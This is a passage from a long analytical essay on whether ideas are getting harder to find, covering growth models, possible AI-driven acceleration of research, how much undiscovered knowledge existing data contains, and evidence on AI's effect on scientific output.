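Part of the dispute is about what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define it as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" An essay published by the OECD gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Because yields started at 100 bushels and ended near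 150, their growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1%. Ideas therefore became harder to find by Bloom and colleagues' definition, but not if an idea is something that adds a fixed number of bushels.

The economist Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity as a whole rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. He found this pattern in most countries for long periods. If he is right, percentage growth should fall even when the flow of ideas is steady.

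However, additive growth explains only part of the fall in research productivity. At 1.5% a year, American productivity roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so a 1% gain was about three times as large in absolute terms by the end. Research productivity still fell about 14-fold when measured in absolute gains, compared with 41-fold in percentage gains.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues pose a more direct challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026). They separated two steps that Bloom and colleagues had combined, the step from research to ideas and the step from ideas to growth. They used patents to represent ideas and matched the patents to confidential census records of all American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

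Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for inflation, rose over this period. A firm that spent 10% more on research gained about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8% more by the 2010s. The patterns were similar for patents that other firms cited and for breakthrough patents. Earlier research may have missed this because it focused on manufacturers and publicly traded companies. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% by the 2010s.

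Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also tended to have faster growth in sales per worker, and this link was strongest in the later years. But the average firm grew more slowly than its patents and other characteristics would predict. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, and changes in competition or regulation could also be responsible.

The two sets of results conflict less than the titles suggest. In the data Fort and colleagues used, research effort roughly tripled, while the growth they could attribute to firms' own patents stayed fairly consistent. Firms apparently needed more research and more patents to get about the same percentage growth, which is the pattern Bloom and colleagues describe. The two groups disagree mainly about why. If the difficulty is in turning ideas into growth, a machine that found ideas faster might face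 the same difficulty. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, so the ideas that matter most for growth could be harder to find even if patentable ones are not.

Research productivity could also fall because researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a version in which doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of ideas by only about 68%. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of *β* then falls from 3.1 to 2.4, but a tenfold rise in effort still roughly doubles productivity in the long run. In another version, earlier discoveries do not make later ones harder, and the growth rate depends on the logarithm of effort, so a one-off rise in effort would raise the growth rate permanently. That is hard to reconcile with American history, in which effort rose 23-fold and growth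 did not increase, unless something else held growth down.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists other, earlier estimates of the power, which range from 0.02 to 1.44. At the highest estimate, growth would accelerate even with a constant number of researchers. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) reports that Bloom and colleagues' method is prone to error in general, although it worked well in the cases they studied. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* reports that research productivity in German firms fell by 5.2% a year, almost exactly the rate Bloom and colleagues found for the United States.

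### More combinations than anyone can test

New ideas often combine old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make nearly half a million. This seems to favour accelerating growth, since each new idea can be paired with every earlier one.

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as combinations of existing ones. Weitzman compares research to an agricultural station that crosses plant varieties to produce new ones and soon has far more possible crosses than it can grow and evaluate. Growth then depends on how much the economy can spend on turning possible ideas into usable ones. In this model, automation would raise growth by testing and developing ideas, but not by only proposing more of them.

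Most combinations are also worthless. When Romer presented such calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of them were like chicken ice cream. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2022) therefore models the quality of combinations as well as their number. In the model, each recipe either includes or leaves out each of *N* ingredients, so there are 2^*N* possible recipes. Each recipe's productivity is a random draw, and people use only the best recipe they have found.

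The result depends on how rare very good recipes are. In "thin-tailed" distributions, such as the bell curve, extremely high values are very rare. In the exponential distribution, the simplest example, the best of many draws improves only with the logarithm of the number of draws, so productivity would rise in a straight line if researchers tested exponentially more recipes over time.

Jones restores exponential growth by assuming that the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so the number of recipes grows much faster. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, and forty make about a trillion. Good recipes are so scarce that the best one improves only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of recipes, which is proportional to the number of ingredients. The best of the trillion is therefore only about twice as good as the best of the million. If researchers work through ingredients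 at a rate that grows by 2% a year, productivity also grows by 2% a year.

Brute-force search therefore helps less as a field gains ingredients. A machine that tested 1,000 times as many recipes would have the same effect as adding ten ingredients. That would improve the best recipe by about half in a field with 20 ingredients, but by only 1% in a field with 1,000. A machine that could tell which recipes were worth testing might do much better, because it would not be drawing at random.

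Jones tests his model against an older one by Samuel Kortum, in which very good ideas are more common and each success raises productivity by a percentage. Kortum's model needs only a constant yearly flow of valuable ideas to sustain exponential growth, while Jones's needs a rising flow of smaller ones. The yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen, which supports Jones. But Park, Leahey and Funk found that the number of highly disruptive papers was roughly constant, which fits Kortum's model. The choice between the models therefore again depends on what counts as a valuable idea.

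Making research easier could also change which ideas people combine. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) presents a model in which AI makes it easier to combine ideas and draws more firms into research, but the firms increasingly combine ideas that are close together. Beyond a certain level of automation in the model, the loss from combining closer ideas outweighs the gains, and further automation slows the growth of knowledge.

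### When machines supply the research effort

So far, the equation has taken research effort as given. If machines do the research, effort depends on the stock of ideas, because better ideas make better machines. Suppose the number of machines stays fixed, but each 1% rise in the stock of ideas raises the research they can do by *η*%. The power on the stock then rises from *φ* to *φ* + *η*, and growth accelerates if that sum exceeds one, which means *η* has to exceed *β*. With the aggregate estimate, a 1% rise in the stock would have to make the same machines more than 3.1% more productive at research.

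The condition is easier to meet if the economy can also build more machines. Suppose machines can replace people in every task, and the economy doubles its machines and all other inputs. Output doubles even without new ideas. Research effort also doubles, which eventually raises productivity by 25% if *β* is 3.1. Output is then 2.5 times its original level, and the economy can invest the surplus in even more machines, so growth accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find.

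Some inputs, such as land, can't be doubled. Using Bloom and colleagues' data, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that explosive growth remains possible despite this, as long as doubling everything the economy can build raises output by at least about 60% before any improvement in ideas. Research then raises output by another 25%, which doubles it overall (1.6 × 1.25 = 2).

Predictions of explosive growth depend mainly on the assumption that machines can replace people in every task. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds on a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which AI could produce explosive growth if it fully automated both production and research, but a few remaining human tasks could prevent this. When every task is essential, unlimited amounts of some tasks cannot make up for a shortage of another. *A.I. and Our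 Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers can do almost instantly, although people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates an upper limit on the research a fixed number of people could do if machines did unlimited amounts of the automated tasks and the people concentrated on the rest. With his estimate of how poorly research tasks substitute for one another, automating half the tasks raises total research at most sixfold, and automating 90% raises it at most about 370-fold.

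Even a 370-fold increase would be a one-off gain if automation stopped there. Tadepalli's estimate concerns AI research, but if it applied to research in general and *β* were 3.1, productivity would eventually be about 6.7 times what it would otherwise have been, a gain equal to 137 years of ordinary progress. Growth would then return to 1.4% a year, because it would again depend on how fast human effort grew.

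Jones and Tonetti simulated how quickly the American economy might approach or escape this limit. They assume that automation continues to spread, because new ideas improve machines and better machines take over more tasks. If AI resembles past automation, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry did, incomes become infinite in the model around 2060. This happens only once machines have taken over the last human tasks. An earlier version includes a case in which a few tasks always need people, and long-run growth in that case falls to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks.

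The dates are very uncertain. Jones and Tonetti had no direct records of which tasks industries had automated in each year, so they asked ChatGPT for estimates, a step they call heroic. Their historical result is more informative. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even though existing machines would have kept improving. Growth was steady in the past even with a great deal of automation, so continued automation is not by itself a reason to expect growth to speed up.

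Feedback can also fail to speed up growth because the machines use up scarce resources or produce too many unreliable claims. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (Dolgonosov, 2026) starts from an equation in which existing knowledge helps produce new knowledge, and the rate of production approaches infinity at a fixed date. It then adds limits on energy and other resources, and losses from obsolescence and false information. Depending on the balance of these factors, production levels off or falls to zero. The model shows that feedback does not guarantee acceleration, but the data to calibrate its full version do not yet exist.

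### Is AI research close to the threshold?

Feedback should be strongest in AI research, since AI can do some of the research. Two models from autumn 2026 are attempts to measure whether that feedback is already strong enough to speed up growth.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask what would happen if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped increasing. Algorithms would still affect their own progress through two feedback loops. In the first, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI improves algorithms further. In the second, today's algorithms affect tomorrow's directly, partly because improvements become harder to find. If a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the yearly flow of further improvements by more than 1% through both loops combined, progress accelerates on its own. If it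 raises the flow by exactly 1%, growth is steady, and if by less, growth fades.

To estimate whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' results on many tests. They calculated that each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI has helped engineers since coding agents appeared suggest a gain of about 9%, which would not currently be enough. But the gain has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold in the near future.

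Tadepalli splits the feedback into two parts. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough for growth to speed up. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still have to do hold research back. Improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more and more tasks.

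He expresses each part as a return, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Acceleration requires both returns to exceed one. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both uncertainty ranges extend below one. Progress accelerated in 49% of simulations that drew values from these ranges. The speed of efficiency gains mattered most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency gains accelerated, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

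In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates all of research, but progress can still accelerate without limit because the share left to humans shrinks towards zero as AI improves. That share has to shrink quickly enough, since a task that machines could never do would cap growth. Outside observers can't yet tell whether the tasks now left to humans include one like that.

Both results put AI research near the threshold, so they are closer than they first appear, but neither is a forecast. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that researchers need to train models and run experiments, and limits on it could stop an acceleration that his model allows. Both studies also hold hardware fixed, although companies are adding to it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues more confidently that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, but describes the evidence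 as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

Faster progress in AI would also not necessarily make knowledge grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving AI algorithms, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. The narrow abilities could improve faster while the broad ones, which may depend more on data and computing power, kept improving at their old pace.

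### Has growth accelerated before?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that technological progress is exponential and that its exponential rate is rising. He expected the 21st century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His evidence included computing, where the doubling time for calculations per dollar had shrunk from about three years in the early 20th century to about one year. A shrinking doubling time means growth is accelerating in the strict sense, but this example covers only one technology.

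Robin Hanson's *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) describes growth as speeding up in rare jumps. By his estimates, the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years after they began to farm, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth was fairly steady within each era. The two transitions shortened the doubling time by factors of about 280 and 60, so another jump of similar size would reduce it to between about three weeks and three months. Two jumps are very little evidence about a third, but they show that growth can become much faster after centuries at a steady rate.

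Jonathan Huebner found the opposite trend in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He took about 7,200 innovations from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. Innovations per person peaked in 1873 and then declined. But the population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so this rate would have fallen by over three-quarters even if the number of innovations a year had stayed the same. Huebner's result is therefore evidence of falling output per person, in line with Bloom and colleagues, but weak evidence that innovation as a whole was slowing.

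Theodore Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the growth of complexity and change*, compared several lists of the most important milestones since the beginning of the universe. The milestones get closer together over time, which seems to support Kurzweil. Modis argued that a logistic curve also fits them and that the pace of change was near its peak around the end of the 20th century. Logistic and exponential curves look almost the same until the halfway point, so the milestones can't show which one is right. People also remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, which would make milestones bunch together towards the present even if change were steady.

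Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used economic statistics instead of lists of discoveries. In his model, growth can explode if computers and software are good substitutes for other inputs to production, above all labour. If they are poor substitutes, even very rapid progress in computing eventually makes little difference to growth. The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, so rapid progress in computing does not by itself show whether economic growth will speed up.

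Nordhaus applied six tests to American data that ended around 2014. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour were inconclusive because they were too close to the threshold for explosive growth. Productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year between 2000 and 2014. Capital should grow faster than output before an explosion, but it had not. He also checked whether official statistics were missing the benefits of information technology. If they were, productivity should have surged in industries that used the technology, but there was no such surge.

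The other two tests were weakly positive. Capital owners' share of income had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, and information technology and intellectual property made up a growing share of capital. But when Nordhaus extended these trends, growth took about a century or longer to reach 20% a year, his definition of a singularity.

Nordhaus's data end before companies had language models. They show that half a century of computers did not cause growth to accelerate, but they provide little evidence about AI that can do research. His tests could still detect an acceleration caused by such AI. He warns that faster productivity growth alone would not be enough to identify machines as the cause, since it could have many causes. Machines would more likely be responsible if capital's share of income also rose and information technology made up a growing share of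 capital.

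## How much undiscovered knowledge does existing information contain?

Existing records contain conclusions that nobody has drawn, and a better reasoner could reach some of them without new observations. Nobody knows how many there are, and the number varies greatly by subject. Every provable theorem already follows from axioms that mathematicians have written down, but nobody can determine how often a drug harms people from papers written before anyone took it.

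### Goetz's argument from evolution

Phil Goetz made the boldest claim about this in *Information theory and FOOM*. The argument has five steps:

1. People get diminishing returns from information. A discovery takes more money, data and scientists today than it did in 1900.
2. Evolution gets increasing returns from genetic information. Half the information in human DNA would be enough to build a bacterium at best, but 95 to 99% of it would build a chimpanzee.
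3. Producing knowledge from information is like producing intelligence from genetic information.
4. People could therefore infer far more from what they already know than they have so far.
5. An AI might be much better at drawing those inferences, so knowledge could grow explosively.

The second step relies on surveys of proteins, which consist of reusable modules called domains. Goetz calculates that 64% of known domains had evolved by about two billion years ago, when the ancestors of plants and animals split from bacteria. Most of the information in genomes therefore arose long before intelligence did.

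Goetz turns this history into a formula by assuming that genetic information, *i*, grows with the logarithm of time and that intelligence grows exponentially with time. Intelligence is then *e* raised to the power *e*^*i*. As *i* rises from 1 to 2 to 3, intelligence rises from about 15 to 1,600 to 530 million. If knowledge could grow with scientific information in a similar way, people would have made only a minuscule fraction of the discoveries possible from the information they have recorded.

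Goetz called these assumptions irresponsible and had not fitted the curves to data. The size of the result depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. It also depends on the unit of information. If the unit were half as large, *i* would go from 2 to 6 instead of from 1 to 3, and intelligence would rise by a factor of about 10^172 instead of 35 million. Goetz also conceded that drawing so many inferences would take vast computing resources, and that the universe might not have room to store them.

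### Why evolution is a poor guide

Goetz labelled the third step "Weak point", and it is weaker than the label suggests, because evolution does not work from a fixed body of information. Which organisms survive depends on the environment, so the surviving genes carry some new information about it. This is closer to running new experiments than to rereading old ones. Goetz calculated in the comments that if the members of a population compete in pairs, each contest yields one bit. A population of a million could therefore gain up to half a million bits in a generation.

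Someone also objected that an animal depends on information outside its genes, such as its upbringing and culture. Goetz agreed that more complex creatures get more information from their surroundings, but counted this as part of the intelligence that genes produce. But a chimpanzee knows more than a bacterium largely because it can observe more, so the comparison could equally support the view that a better reasoner would need new observations.

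Other replies questioned how Goetz measured genetic information. One pointed out that an organism depends on when its genes are active as well as on which proteins they encode. A computer program cut up and rearranged would contain the same number of bits but would probably do nothing useful. Goetz answered that far less DNA regulates genes than encodes proteins. Later research suggests the opposite. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves about 8% of the human genome, while only about 1% encodes proteins. Much of the preserved DNA that doesn't encode proteins helps regulate genes, so genomes may have kept gaining information long after most protein domains existed.

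Someone pointed out that life began about 3.7 billion years ago, earlier than Goetz had assumed. Goetz conceded that this correction could make the growth of genetic information more linear and remove one of the exponentials, which would reduce intelligence from 530 million to 20 when *i* is 3.

In another reply, a commenter asked whether science might be near the top of an S-curve, with most of what can be learned from its data already found, in which case an AI would soon run out of conclusions too. The commenter cited Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*, which found that major discoveries had already declined from a 19th-century peak in data ending in 1950. Goetz acknowledged that this possibility called for a more complicated analysis but did not attempt one. The decline is weak evidence that the data are exhausted, because it could also mean that people were reaching the limits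 of what they could work out from the data.

Another objection was that "important knowledge" is too vague for mathematics of this kind. Goetz replied that the estimates cover every case up to the one where all raw information counts as important. This answers the objection for human knowledge. But intelligence also has no agreed unit, and the claim of increasing returns depends on how intelligence is measured. Goetz could still be right that much remains to be inferred, but the history of evolution gives no usable estimate of how much.

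### What computation can and cannot add

Information theory sets a limit for any reasoner, however intelligent. Suppose some fact about the world, *X*, affects a set of data, *Y*, and someone calculates a result, *Z*, from those data alone. The data-processing inequality states that

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

where *I* is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. No calculation can make the result more informative about the fact than the data were. If two different number plates would have produced exactly the same blurred photograph, no software can tell from the photograph which one it was. Software can still make a better guess if it knows which plates the police have issued, but that is additional data.

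The inequality doesn't account for the amount of computation required, which often prevents people from using information they already have. The number 8,051 contains all the information needed to find its prime factors, 83 and 97, but finding them takes a little work. For a suitable number with 600 digits, no ordinary computer could finish that work in a human lifetime. Computation can therefore produce a great deal of new knowledge without adding any information about the world.

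Mathematical proof is the clearest case of undiscovered knowledge in existing information. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that in May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The AI combined ideas already in the literature and needed no new observation. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the result genuine conceptual progress because the AI also introduced some small new abstractions.

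A drug trial, however, may contain no evidence of rare side effects. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and researchers test it on 3,000 people. There is a 74% chance that none of them will suffer liver failure, and the trial's record of liver failures will then look the same as a safe drug's. A good reasoner might still suspect the drug if chemically similar ones have damaged livers, but researchers would need to observe about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

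Many scientific questions fall between these extremes. In the comments on Goetz's essay, someone asked whether computers could work out the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Goetz replied that this would take far more computing power than anyone had. Someone else added that many proteins fold with help from other molecules, so an accurate calculation would have to simulate a large part of the cell. In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold got around both problems by learning from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured. It predicted many others almost as accurately as an experiment could. The measurements contained far more knowledge than people had drawn from them, although collecting them had taken decades.

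Even a large store of conclusions that nobody has drawn yet would not by itself permanently speed up the growth of knowledge. A system that drew ten times as many conclusions from every paper would produce only a one-time gain, unless it kept improving or information began to grow faster. Mathematics is less constrained in this way because each new theorem can be a starting point for others.

### Conclusions hidden in published papers

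Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic demonstration that scientific papers contain unnoticed conclusions. If some papers connect A with B, and others connect B with C, then A may affect C even though nobody has suggested it. In 1986 Swanson noticed papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Separate papers reported that people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off circulation to the fingers, tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

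A small controlled trial in 1989 found that fish oil improved cold tolerance in patients with the primary form of the disease, but not in those whose symptoms came from another illness. Swanson also used published papers to connect magnesium deficiency with migraine, and later trials of magnesium had mixed results. In both cases, reading produced a hypothesis that researchers had to test in new patients. These two famous examples can't show how often such connections hold, because nobody kept a comparable record of the failures.

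Occasionally, existing data are enough to settle a question. In 1992, Joseph Lau and colleagues combined the results of 33 trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in the order they had appeared. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had together shown that the drug reduced deaths after a heart attack. Another 25 trials, with more than 34,000 patients, hardly changed the estimate. Anyone who had combined the first eight trials could have had the answer 15 years before the last trial ended.

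Language models can now search a whole field for such information. In *VerifiedLab*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2026) used them to read 10,258 papers published between 2021 and April 2025 on perovskite solar cells, which absorb light with a crystalline material that is cheap to make. For the most efficient device in each paper, one model filled in 97 fields, such as the cell's layers, the steps used to make it and its measured performance. Two models then checked every field against written rules.

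Yao and colleagues tested whether models trained on these records could predict the efficiency of devices reported later. They trained the models on 5,422 devices from papers published up to 2023, tuned them on 2,170 from 2024, and tested them once on 858 from 2025. The models' only input was each device's recipe. The researchers removed every performance measurement and the papers' titles, because 610 titles contained a percentage that was usually the device's efficiency.

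Every trained model clearly outperformed always guessing the average efficiency from the training years. That is a low bar because solar cells were improving. The share of devices above 20% efficiency rose from 43.5% in the training data to 65.5% in 2025. Models given the whole recipe predicted efficiency better than models given 18 features chosen by experts, so the papers contained useful information that the experts' list left out. General training was not enough for Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose language model, which predicted almost the same efficiency for every device unless it received examples from the database.

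The test shows less about invention, because people had already designed and built the 2025 devices and the models only predicted how well they would work. A laboratory could use such predictions to choose which recipes to try first, but it would still have to try them. The records are also one-sided, because researchers tend to publish their successes and the database includes only the best device in each paper. An additive that ruined cells in many laboratories may be missing from the database.

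Some details can't be extracted from the papers because the researchers never reported them. In 100 papers that experts annotated by hand, more than a third of the fields were blank for this reason. Other details were reported but hard to extract. The models often attached a concentration or a test condition to the wrong device or step, and the strongest models entered plausible wrong values more often than they left values out. Data on how long cells last were so unreliable that Yao and colleagues excluded them from their predictions. Better models could correct these mistakes, but the unreported details can only come from the original researchers or from people who repeat their experiments.

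*An Autonomous Scientific Knowledge Generation Framework for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Datta, 2026) argues that unusable records, rather than weak algorithms, have become the main obstacle in materials science. Datta's system collected about 1,000 papers on materials whose optical properties change in an electric field. He ran eight of them through the whole process, which produced 29 records that the system merged into seven. This shows that the process can work, but eight papers are far too few to indicate how much knowledge the others contain.

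### Could a machine derive general relativity from the science of 1911?

A more ambitious test would require a new theory. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing for general intelligence by training a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar proposal, with special relativity and knowledge from before 1905 as one example.

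General relativity is a good example because Einstein needed few new observations. By 1911 physicists had special relativity and the geometry of curved spaces, and they had confirmed very precisely that different materials fall at the same rate. Astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's success shows that this information was enough for a person to reach the theory.

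The observations available in 1911 were not enough to establish general relativity. Replying to a forum comment by eqmvii, someone suggested that a model might work out all the mathematics of the theory and still attribute Mercury's motion to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. That conclusion would not have been foolish in 1911, because astronomers had found Neptune by the same kind of reasoning in 1846. General relativity explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet, but most physicists accepted it only after astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the eclipse of 1919.

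Early attempts at such tests have mostly failed. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. According to 张, Hla gave it observations that had puzzled physicists and the falling-lift thought experiment that helped Einstein towards general relativity. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the light quanta Einstein proposed in 1905. But the model did not develop the idea, and most of its answers only imitated the style of old physics texts.

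In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model they trained on texts published before 1931. They wanted to use it to predict later scientific results, but found it hard to keep later knowledge out because archives contain wrong dates and digitising old documents introduces errors. The model could sometimes correctly answer questions about the 1950s. A model that has seen later text might pass Hassabis's test because it had read about the answer.

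Removing later knowledge from a model's training text can also weaken its reasoning, because the model learns to reason from that text. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie learned from 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, taken from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. FineWeb, a public collection of modern web text, has about 15 trillion tokens, more than 50 times as many. Talkie may therefore fail to derive a theory because the model is weak, even if the evidence was sufficient. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving modern models famous discoveries as puzzles with the technical terms removed, but a modern model may recognise the puzzle and recite the solution.

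In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy expects language models to fail for a deeper reason. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction derives consequences from premises, induction finds general rules in many examples, and abduction proposes a new explanation. He accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's premises. But he argues that there were too few observations to find those premises by induction, and that language models have no mechanism for abduction. He suggests that models that simulate the physical world might provide that mechanism.

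Zahavy's historical point is stronger than his claim about what language models can never do. One case does not show that all language models lack a certain kind of reasoning, and the abstractions in the Erdős result suggest that AI can contribute more than routine deduction. Still, a model can make good predictions without finding the theory behind them. Mullainathan and colleagues gave a specialised model the orbits of many simulated planets, all generated by Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from the orbits, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system. The data were sufficient to identify the one simple law behind them, but the model lacked a way to find it.

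Even if a machine derived general relativity from the science of 1911, this would not show how much else those records contained, because the test starts from a theory that somebody managed to derive. A broader test would score a model on all the major discoveries made after its cut-off. For a cut-off of 1930, these would include Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable, which a good enough reasoner might have reached from the logic of 1930. The discoveries would also include the muon, a heavier relative of the electron that physicists found in cosmic rays that same year. Nobody had predicted it, and they could identify it only by studying the tracks it left in their detectors.

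## Has AI raised the rate of discovery?

AI has raised the number of papers its users write. In mathematics, it has helped settle more famous problems in six months than people had settled in the previous three decades. Both are increases in yearly output, but it is much less clear whether AI has raised the growth rate of knowledge, because the mathematical results are very recent and few other sciences have a comparable way to count discoveries.

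### More papers from the same researchers

Researchers who use language models to write their papers seem to produce substantially more of them. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The preprints dated from January 2018 to June 2024 and came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

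To detect AI-assisted writing, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and recorded how the vocabulary changed. They counted an author as an adopter of language models from the first paper whose abstract showed similar vocabulary. They then compared how many papers adopters posted before and after that date, using similar non-adopters as a control group.

After researchers adopted AI, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The gains ranged from 24% for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89% for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia. This suggests that much of the benefit came from making it easier to write in English. Someone who can write up a finding in a week instead of a month will publish more, even if they make discoveries no faster.

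Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models caused the increase. Authors entering a productive period post more papers, which gives the detector more chances to flag one, and some of these authors would have become more productive without AI. In the other direction, the detector misses people who edit the AI's text heavily, so the control group probably includes some AI users, which makes the effect look smaller.

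More papers also do not necessarily mean more established claims. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Polished writing is therefore no longer a sign of careful work, though this does not prove that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. Reviewers have lost one quick way to pick out good papers just as the number of papers is rising.

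Even if language models caused the whole increase, it would be a one-off gain. Suppose all researchers adopted them over five years and each wrote 36% more papers. Yearly output would grow by nearly 12% a year during that period, up from about 5%, and then growth would return to 5%, leaving the literature about six years ahead of its old path. Growth would stay higher only if later models kept adding gains of similar size. That is possible, since the data end before models that reason at length arrived, and Kusumegi and colleagues expect later effects to be much larger.

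They also found signs that AI widens what people read. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. People who reached arXiv through Bing then opened books 26% more often than those who came through Google, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited. Authors who adopted language models also cited slightly newer works. These changes are small, but they go against the tendency of large fields to concentrate on already famous papers.

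### AI in the laboratory sciences

Scientists used AI as a research method long before they used it to write. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later accepted by *Nature*) examined 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, for example to classify images, from their titles and abstracts. It found about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total.

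Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. This difference is far bigger than the one Kusumegi and colleagues found, but it comes from comparing different people rather than the same people before and after they adopted a tool. Scientists with more money, better data or more ambition may be more likely to use AI, and would have published more without it. The advantage remained when the study compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes it less likely that these factors explain the whole difference, but such scientists can still differ in all these ways.

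Co-authorship doesn't explain the difference either. Teams that used AI averaged 5.6 scientists, compared with 6.9 for other teams, and most of the reduction was in junior scientists. Dividing the credit for each paper among its authors would therefore make the AI users' advantage even larger.

However, these papers made up only 0.75% of the total over the whole period, too few to have much effect on the growth of the literature even if none of them would have existed without AI. Their share rose by a factor of 11 in geology and 52 in biology between 1980 and 2025, so the effect could be larger in future.

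Hao and colleagues also measured the range of topics. They represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, then compared equal-sized samples of AI papers and other papers. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range, and the narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI research also led to 22% less engagement between scientists in the work that followed it. The most likely explanation for the narrower range is that AI needs data, since its use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data and was hardly related to how well funded or highly cited a topic already was.

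The 4.63% is the difference between AI papers and other papers, so science as a whole may have narrowed much less. This narrowing is also compatible with Kusumegi and colleagues' finding of wider reading. A biologist can find an obscure book through a chatbot but still favour questions for which somebody has already collected labelled images, because their neural network needs a million of them.

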